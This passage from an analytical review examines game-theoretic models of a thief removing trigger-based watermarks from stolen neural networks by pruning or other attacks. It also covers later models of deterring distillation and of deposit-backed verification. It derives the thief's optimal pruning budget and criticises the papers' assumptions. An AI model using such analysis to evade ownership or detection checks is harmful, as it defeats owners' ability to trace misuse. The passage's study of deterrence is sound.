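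Their formula also doesn't always find an equilibrium, because it assumes that the thief picks the best attack against whatever setting the owner has chosen. In the two-layer example, if a successful attack leaves a model with 94% accuracy, the formula gives the thief a payoff of 94, while the true equilibrium gives an average of 47. The higher figure is a reasonable worst case for a security test, but it applies to a thief who knows the owner's setting.

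### Costs without measurements

Huang and Wu (2025), in *A Game Between the Defender and the Attacker*, added costs to both players' payoffs. Each payoff has the form

U = −I − O + R,

where I is an initial cost that the player pays whatever happens, O is a running cost that rises with the strength of the mark or attack, and R is the reward. The owner chooses what share of the training examples carry the mark, and the thief chooses the strength of the attack.

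Huang and Wu's payoffs follow an earlier game in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?* (Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues, 2021), which covers inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to fool a network. In an example based on published test results, one defence reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures from 95.2% to 87.3% and was worth using only if attackers had altered at least about 17% of the inputs. *On the Economics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Merkle, Samsinger and colleagues) later used data to set the values in a game of this kind, and found that some cheap attacks that others had dismissed as irrelevant were feasible. Huang and Wu measured none of their constants and left them all as symbols.

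To solve the game, they reduced it to a weaker and a stronger mark and a weaker and a stronger attack. Let D_w be the extra damage that switching to the stronger attack does to the weaker mark, and D_s the extra damage it does to the stronger mark. Let x be the extra cost of the stronger attack, in the same units. In a mixed equilibrium, the owner uses the weaker mark with probability

(x − D_s) ÷ (D_w − D_s).

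With invented values of D_w = 0.5, D_s = 0.2 and x = 0.35, this is 0.5. The stronger attack is worth its cost against the weaker mark but not against the stronger one. If both marks are equally likely, a thief who can't tell which is present has no reason to prefer either attack. If x were 0.6, the stronger attack would never be worthwhile and the owner would have no reason to randomise.

Comparing extra damage with extra cost makes sense, but the formula no longer includes any dollar amounts. To simplify the algebra, Huang and Wu assume that the running cost is a fixed multiple of the reward, so the rewards cancel out. The owner's best mix is therefore the same whether a clean model is worth $1,000 or $1 billion to the thief. In reality, an attack doesn't become more expensive to run because the stolen model is more valuable. The initial cost also cancels out, because the thief pays it under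 every option, so the game can't be used to judge whether developing the attack was worthwhile.

Another simplification implies that an unmarked network is 100% accurate. More seriously, a single number represents how well both the network's accuracy and its mark survive an attack. The thief's success is 1 minus this number, so an attack that ruins the network can score as well as one that removes the mark cleanly. A separate term penalizes the thief for lost accuracy, but it depends only on the strengths of the mark and the attack, not on the attack's actual effect on the network.

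Huang and Wu analyse only the owner's half of the equilibrium, because the formula for the thief's half has too many parameters. The owner's half isn't enough to show that a mixed equilibrium exists. For example, if the stronger mark is always better for the owner, the owner will use it every time.

### An optimal amount of pruning

The same two researchers and three others later tested a game on a real network. In this game, by Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *An Information Asymmetry Game for Trigger-based DNN Model Watermarking*, the owner has already marked the model and the thief chooses how much of it to prune. The symbols below apply only to this game, and all rates are fractions between 0 and 1:

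- k is the share of neurons the thief deletes.
- ACC₀ is the model's accuracy before pruning.
- WSR₀ is the share of secret queries that receive the preset label before pruning.
- α is the accuracy lost per unit of k.
- a is the rate at which pruning reduces detection of the mark.
- β₁ is the weight the thief gives to detection compared with accuracy.
- c is the cost of pruning per unit of k.

Huang and colleagues assume that accuracy falls in a straight line and that detection falls exponentially. Apart from a small constant for the part of the mark that pruning can't reach, the thief's payoff is

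U = ACC₀ − αk − β₁·WSR₀·e^(−ak) − ck.

The benefit of pruning slightly more is β₁·WSR₀·a·e^(−ak) per unit of k, and the cost is α + c. The benefit shrinks as k rises while the cost stays the same, so the thief should stop when the two are equal:

β₁·WSR₀·a·e^(−ak) = α + c.

Solving for k gives the optimal pruning budget:

k* = (1/a) ln(β₁·WSR₀·a/(α + c)).

If β₁·WSR₀·a is no larger than α + c, even the first deletion isn't worthwhile and k* is 0.

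In the derivation, the exponential curve is an upper bound on detection after an attack, so detection could fall far below it. The abstract incorrectly describes the curve as a lower bound, which is what an owner would want.

In the experiment, the researchers marked a CIFAR-10 network by adding a small square to the corner of 1% of its training pictures. Pruning 5% of the neurons lowered accuracy from 79.47% to 78.85% and detection from 90.39% to 85.04%. They give the optimal budget as 0.0207, or about 2% of the neurons, and pruning that many lowers detection by only about two percentage points.

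This would hardly help a real thief. On the earlier test with 100 secret pictures and a threshold of 20 matches, the copy with 5% of its neurons pruned would average 85 matches, so the owner would almost always catch it. But the payoff rises as much when detection falls from 90% to 88% as when it falls from 21% to 19%, although only the second fall could change the result of the test.

Pruning 5% of the neurons also lowers accuracy by 0.8% of its original value. If earnings fall in proportion, the thief in the earlier example loses $0.4 million and still faces the same expected penalty. The thief's gain falls from $41 million to $40.6 million, so the thief would do better not to prune.

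More pruning might not help either. Across five repetitions of the experiment, the parameter a averaged 1.25. On that curve, detection would still be about 26% if the thief deleted every neuron. In the most vulnerable layer, a was 7.28, and detection would fall to 20% at a budget of about 0.21. That is well above the largest budget tested, 0.05, so the thief might ruin the model before reaching it.

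The optimal attack achieves almost nothing, even by the game's own payoff. With a = 1.25, pruning at the reported optimum raises the payoff by about 0.0003 × β₁ compared with leaving the model alone. If β₁ is 1, that gain is equivalent to 0.03 percentage points of accuracy.

### Two contradictions in the pruning paper

The optimum of 0.0207 appears in the text of Huang and colleagues' paper but not in its table of results for 12 parts of the network. The table gives a theoretical optimum of 0.500 for six parts and 0 for the rest. The best budget found by experiment was 0.03 for each of those six, so 0.500 is about 17 times too high. The text gives the best experimental budget as 0.02, which agrees with 0.0207 but not with the table.

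The six parts have very different values of a, from 0.06 to 7.28, so the formula shouldn't give exactly 0.500 for all of them. The software most likely capped the answer at half the neurons. For four of the six, α is negative, so accuracy rose slightly with pruning. If c is small enough, α + c is also negative, and the formula has no solution because more pruning always looks better.

Readers can't check the 0.0207 from the paper, because it doesn't give β₁ or c, and the result depends heavily on both. The table below uses the reported α of 0.02, an a of 1.25 and an assumed β₁ of 1.

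| Assumed cost of pruning, c | Optimal share of neurons to prune |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0% |
| 1.08 | 2.1% |
| 1.0 | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 62% |
| 0.1 | 100% (the formula gives more) |

If β₁ is 1, c must be about 1.08 to produce the reported optimum. Pruning 1% of the neurons would then reduce the thief's payoff as much as losing 1.08 percentage points of accuracy, which seems far too much. Other values of β₁ would require other values of c, so the close agreement between theory and experiment isn't convincing evidence for the model.

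The second contradiction concerns sparse marks, which occupy only a small share of the neurons. Huang and colleagues assume that concentrating a mark in fewer neurons makes it easier to prune away. Their formula has the same implication, because a is inversely proportional to the share of neurons that carry the mark. All else equal, halving that share doubles a from 1.25 to 2.5, so 5% pruning lowers detection to about 80% instead of 85%. They therefore advise owners to spread the mark out. Yet the abstract and conclusion present sparser marks as more robust.

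The assumption and the formula support spreading the mark out, but the experiment doesn't settle the question because the researchers never varied sparsity. Their notation may have misled them. They call the share of neurons carrying the mark its "sparsity", so a higher value means a less sparse mark.

Another surprising implication of the formula is that training on more marked pictures makes the mark easier to prune away. The researchers didn't test this either, since they kept the share of marked pictures at 1% throughout.

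### What the payoffs leave out

None of the three games includes the thief's best alternative, and this omission matters even in the pruning game. With β₁ at 1, the thief's payoff before pruning is 0.79 − 0.90 = −0.11, and the optimal attack barely changes it. A thief who could get 0 by doing nothing wouldn't use the copy, but the game doesn't include that option.

| | Lukas and colleagues | Huang and Wu | Huang and colleagues |
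|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the attack | Left out | Included but not measured | Included but no value given |
| Detection threshold | Included | Left out | Left out |
| Penalty | Left out | A fixed loss for failure | A weight on detection |
| Keeping the mark | Worth nothing | An attack of zero strength | Pruning nothing |
| Best alternative | Left out | Left out | Left out |

Two of the penalty entries could partly represent punishment. In Huang and Wu's game, the loss from a failed attack could include a fine, but the same constant also sets the weight on lost accuracy, so doubling the fine would double that weight too. In the pruning game, β₁ could stand for the expected penalty if the chance of punishment rose in proportion to the detection rate, but it doesn't when the test uses a threshold.

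These gaps are common in security games. Collins, Xu and Brown (2024), in *Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity*, reviewed 80 papers and found that calculating an equilibrium usually requires complete information about the attacker's abilities and preferences, which defenders seldom have. They still concluded that every approach gives at least partial guidance, and recommended basing a game's values on what defenders can observe.

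The watermark games do offer some guidance of this kind. Lukas and colleagues' table shows an owner how a mark performs against an attacker who also chooses good settings. Huang and Wu's formula shows when an owner can benefit from keeping the strength of a mark secret. The pruning paper is most useful for its measurements of how accuracy and detection change together. An owner could convert each detection rate into a chance of failing the test, add estimates of the penalty and of the thief's loss from reduced accuracy, and compare the result with the thief's alternatives. This would need no equilibrium, because the owner chooses the mark before the thief attacks it.

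### Related models from 2026

No watermark game from 2026 seems to include all the missing terms, but models of related problems include several of them. The closest is by Sen, Wu and Ziani (2026), in *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?*. A competitor buys answers from an established company's model for distillation and sells access to the resulting model. If the chance of detection is d, the competitor's expected profit is

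(1 − d) × revenue − d × penalty − cost of the answers.

The chance of detection rises with the number of tokens the competitor buys, and a competitor that is caught must pay the penalty and leave the market. A competitor can instead stay out of the market and earn 0. The competitor's payoff therefore includes the chance of punishment and the option of doing nothing, and a watermark game needs both.

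Sen and colleagues prove that some finite penalty will stop all distillation if the chance of detection rises at a suitable rate as the competitor buys more tokens. That penalty may be impractically large. In the special case they work out, it is at least the most revenue the market could produce at the established company's price, divided by the chance of catching a competitor that has bought a single token. If the market could produce $100 million and that chance is one in a million, the penalty is at least $100 trillion. A much smaller penalty would be enough if some distillation were allowed.

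The model also includes a competitor that trains honestly on data from elsewhere, but only as a separate scenario for comparison. The distilling competitor can't switch to honest training, so its best alternative is always worth 0. If it could earn $30 million by training honestly, a smaller penalty would deter it, because the penalty would only have to reduce the profit from distillation to below $30 million, rather than below 0.

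Sen and colleagues suggest that when distillation can't be detected, the established company should release a smaller, cheaper model of its own. Doing so can always drive the competitor out in the short term, but may cost the company more than it recovers. An owner whose watermark is easy to remove could do something similar to lower V, the value of the stolen model to the thief, instead of trying to raise the cost of removal.

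Two other models make the penalty more certain by collecting the money in advance. *OVIG* (2026) proposes a way to check whether a company hired to train a model did the work properly. The company pays a deposit and loses some or all of it if it fails the check. As long as the check is more likely to reject cheating than honest work, the customer can set the payment and deposit high enough to make cheating unprofitable. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) studies companies that repeatedly run AI models for customers. Each company's deposit stays at risk for a period after it asks to withdraw the money, so it can't cheat and leave before anyone notices.

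A thief won't pay a deposit, but an owner could require one from a licensee before handing over a marked copy. The owner could then collect at least part of the penalty even if the licensee later went bankrupt or moved abroad.
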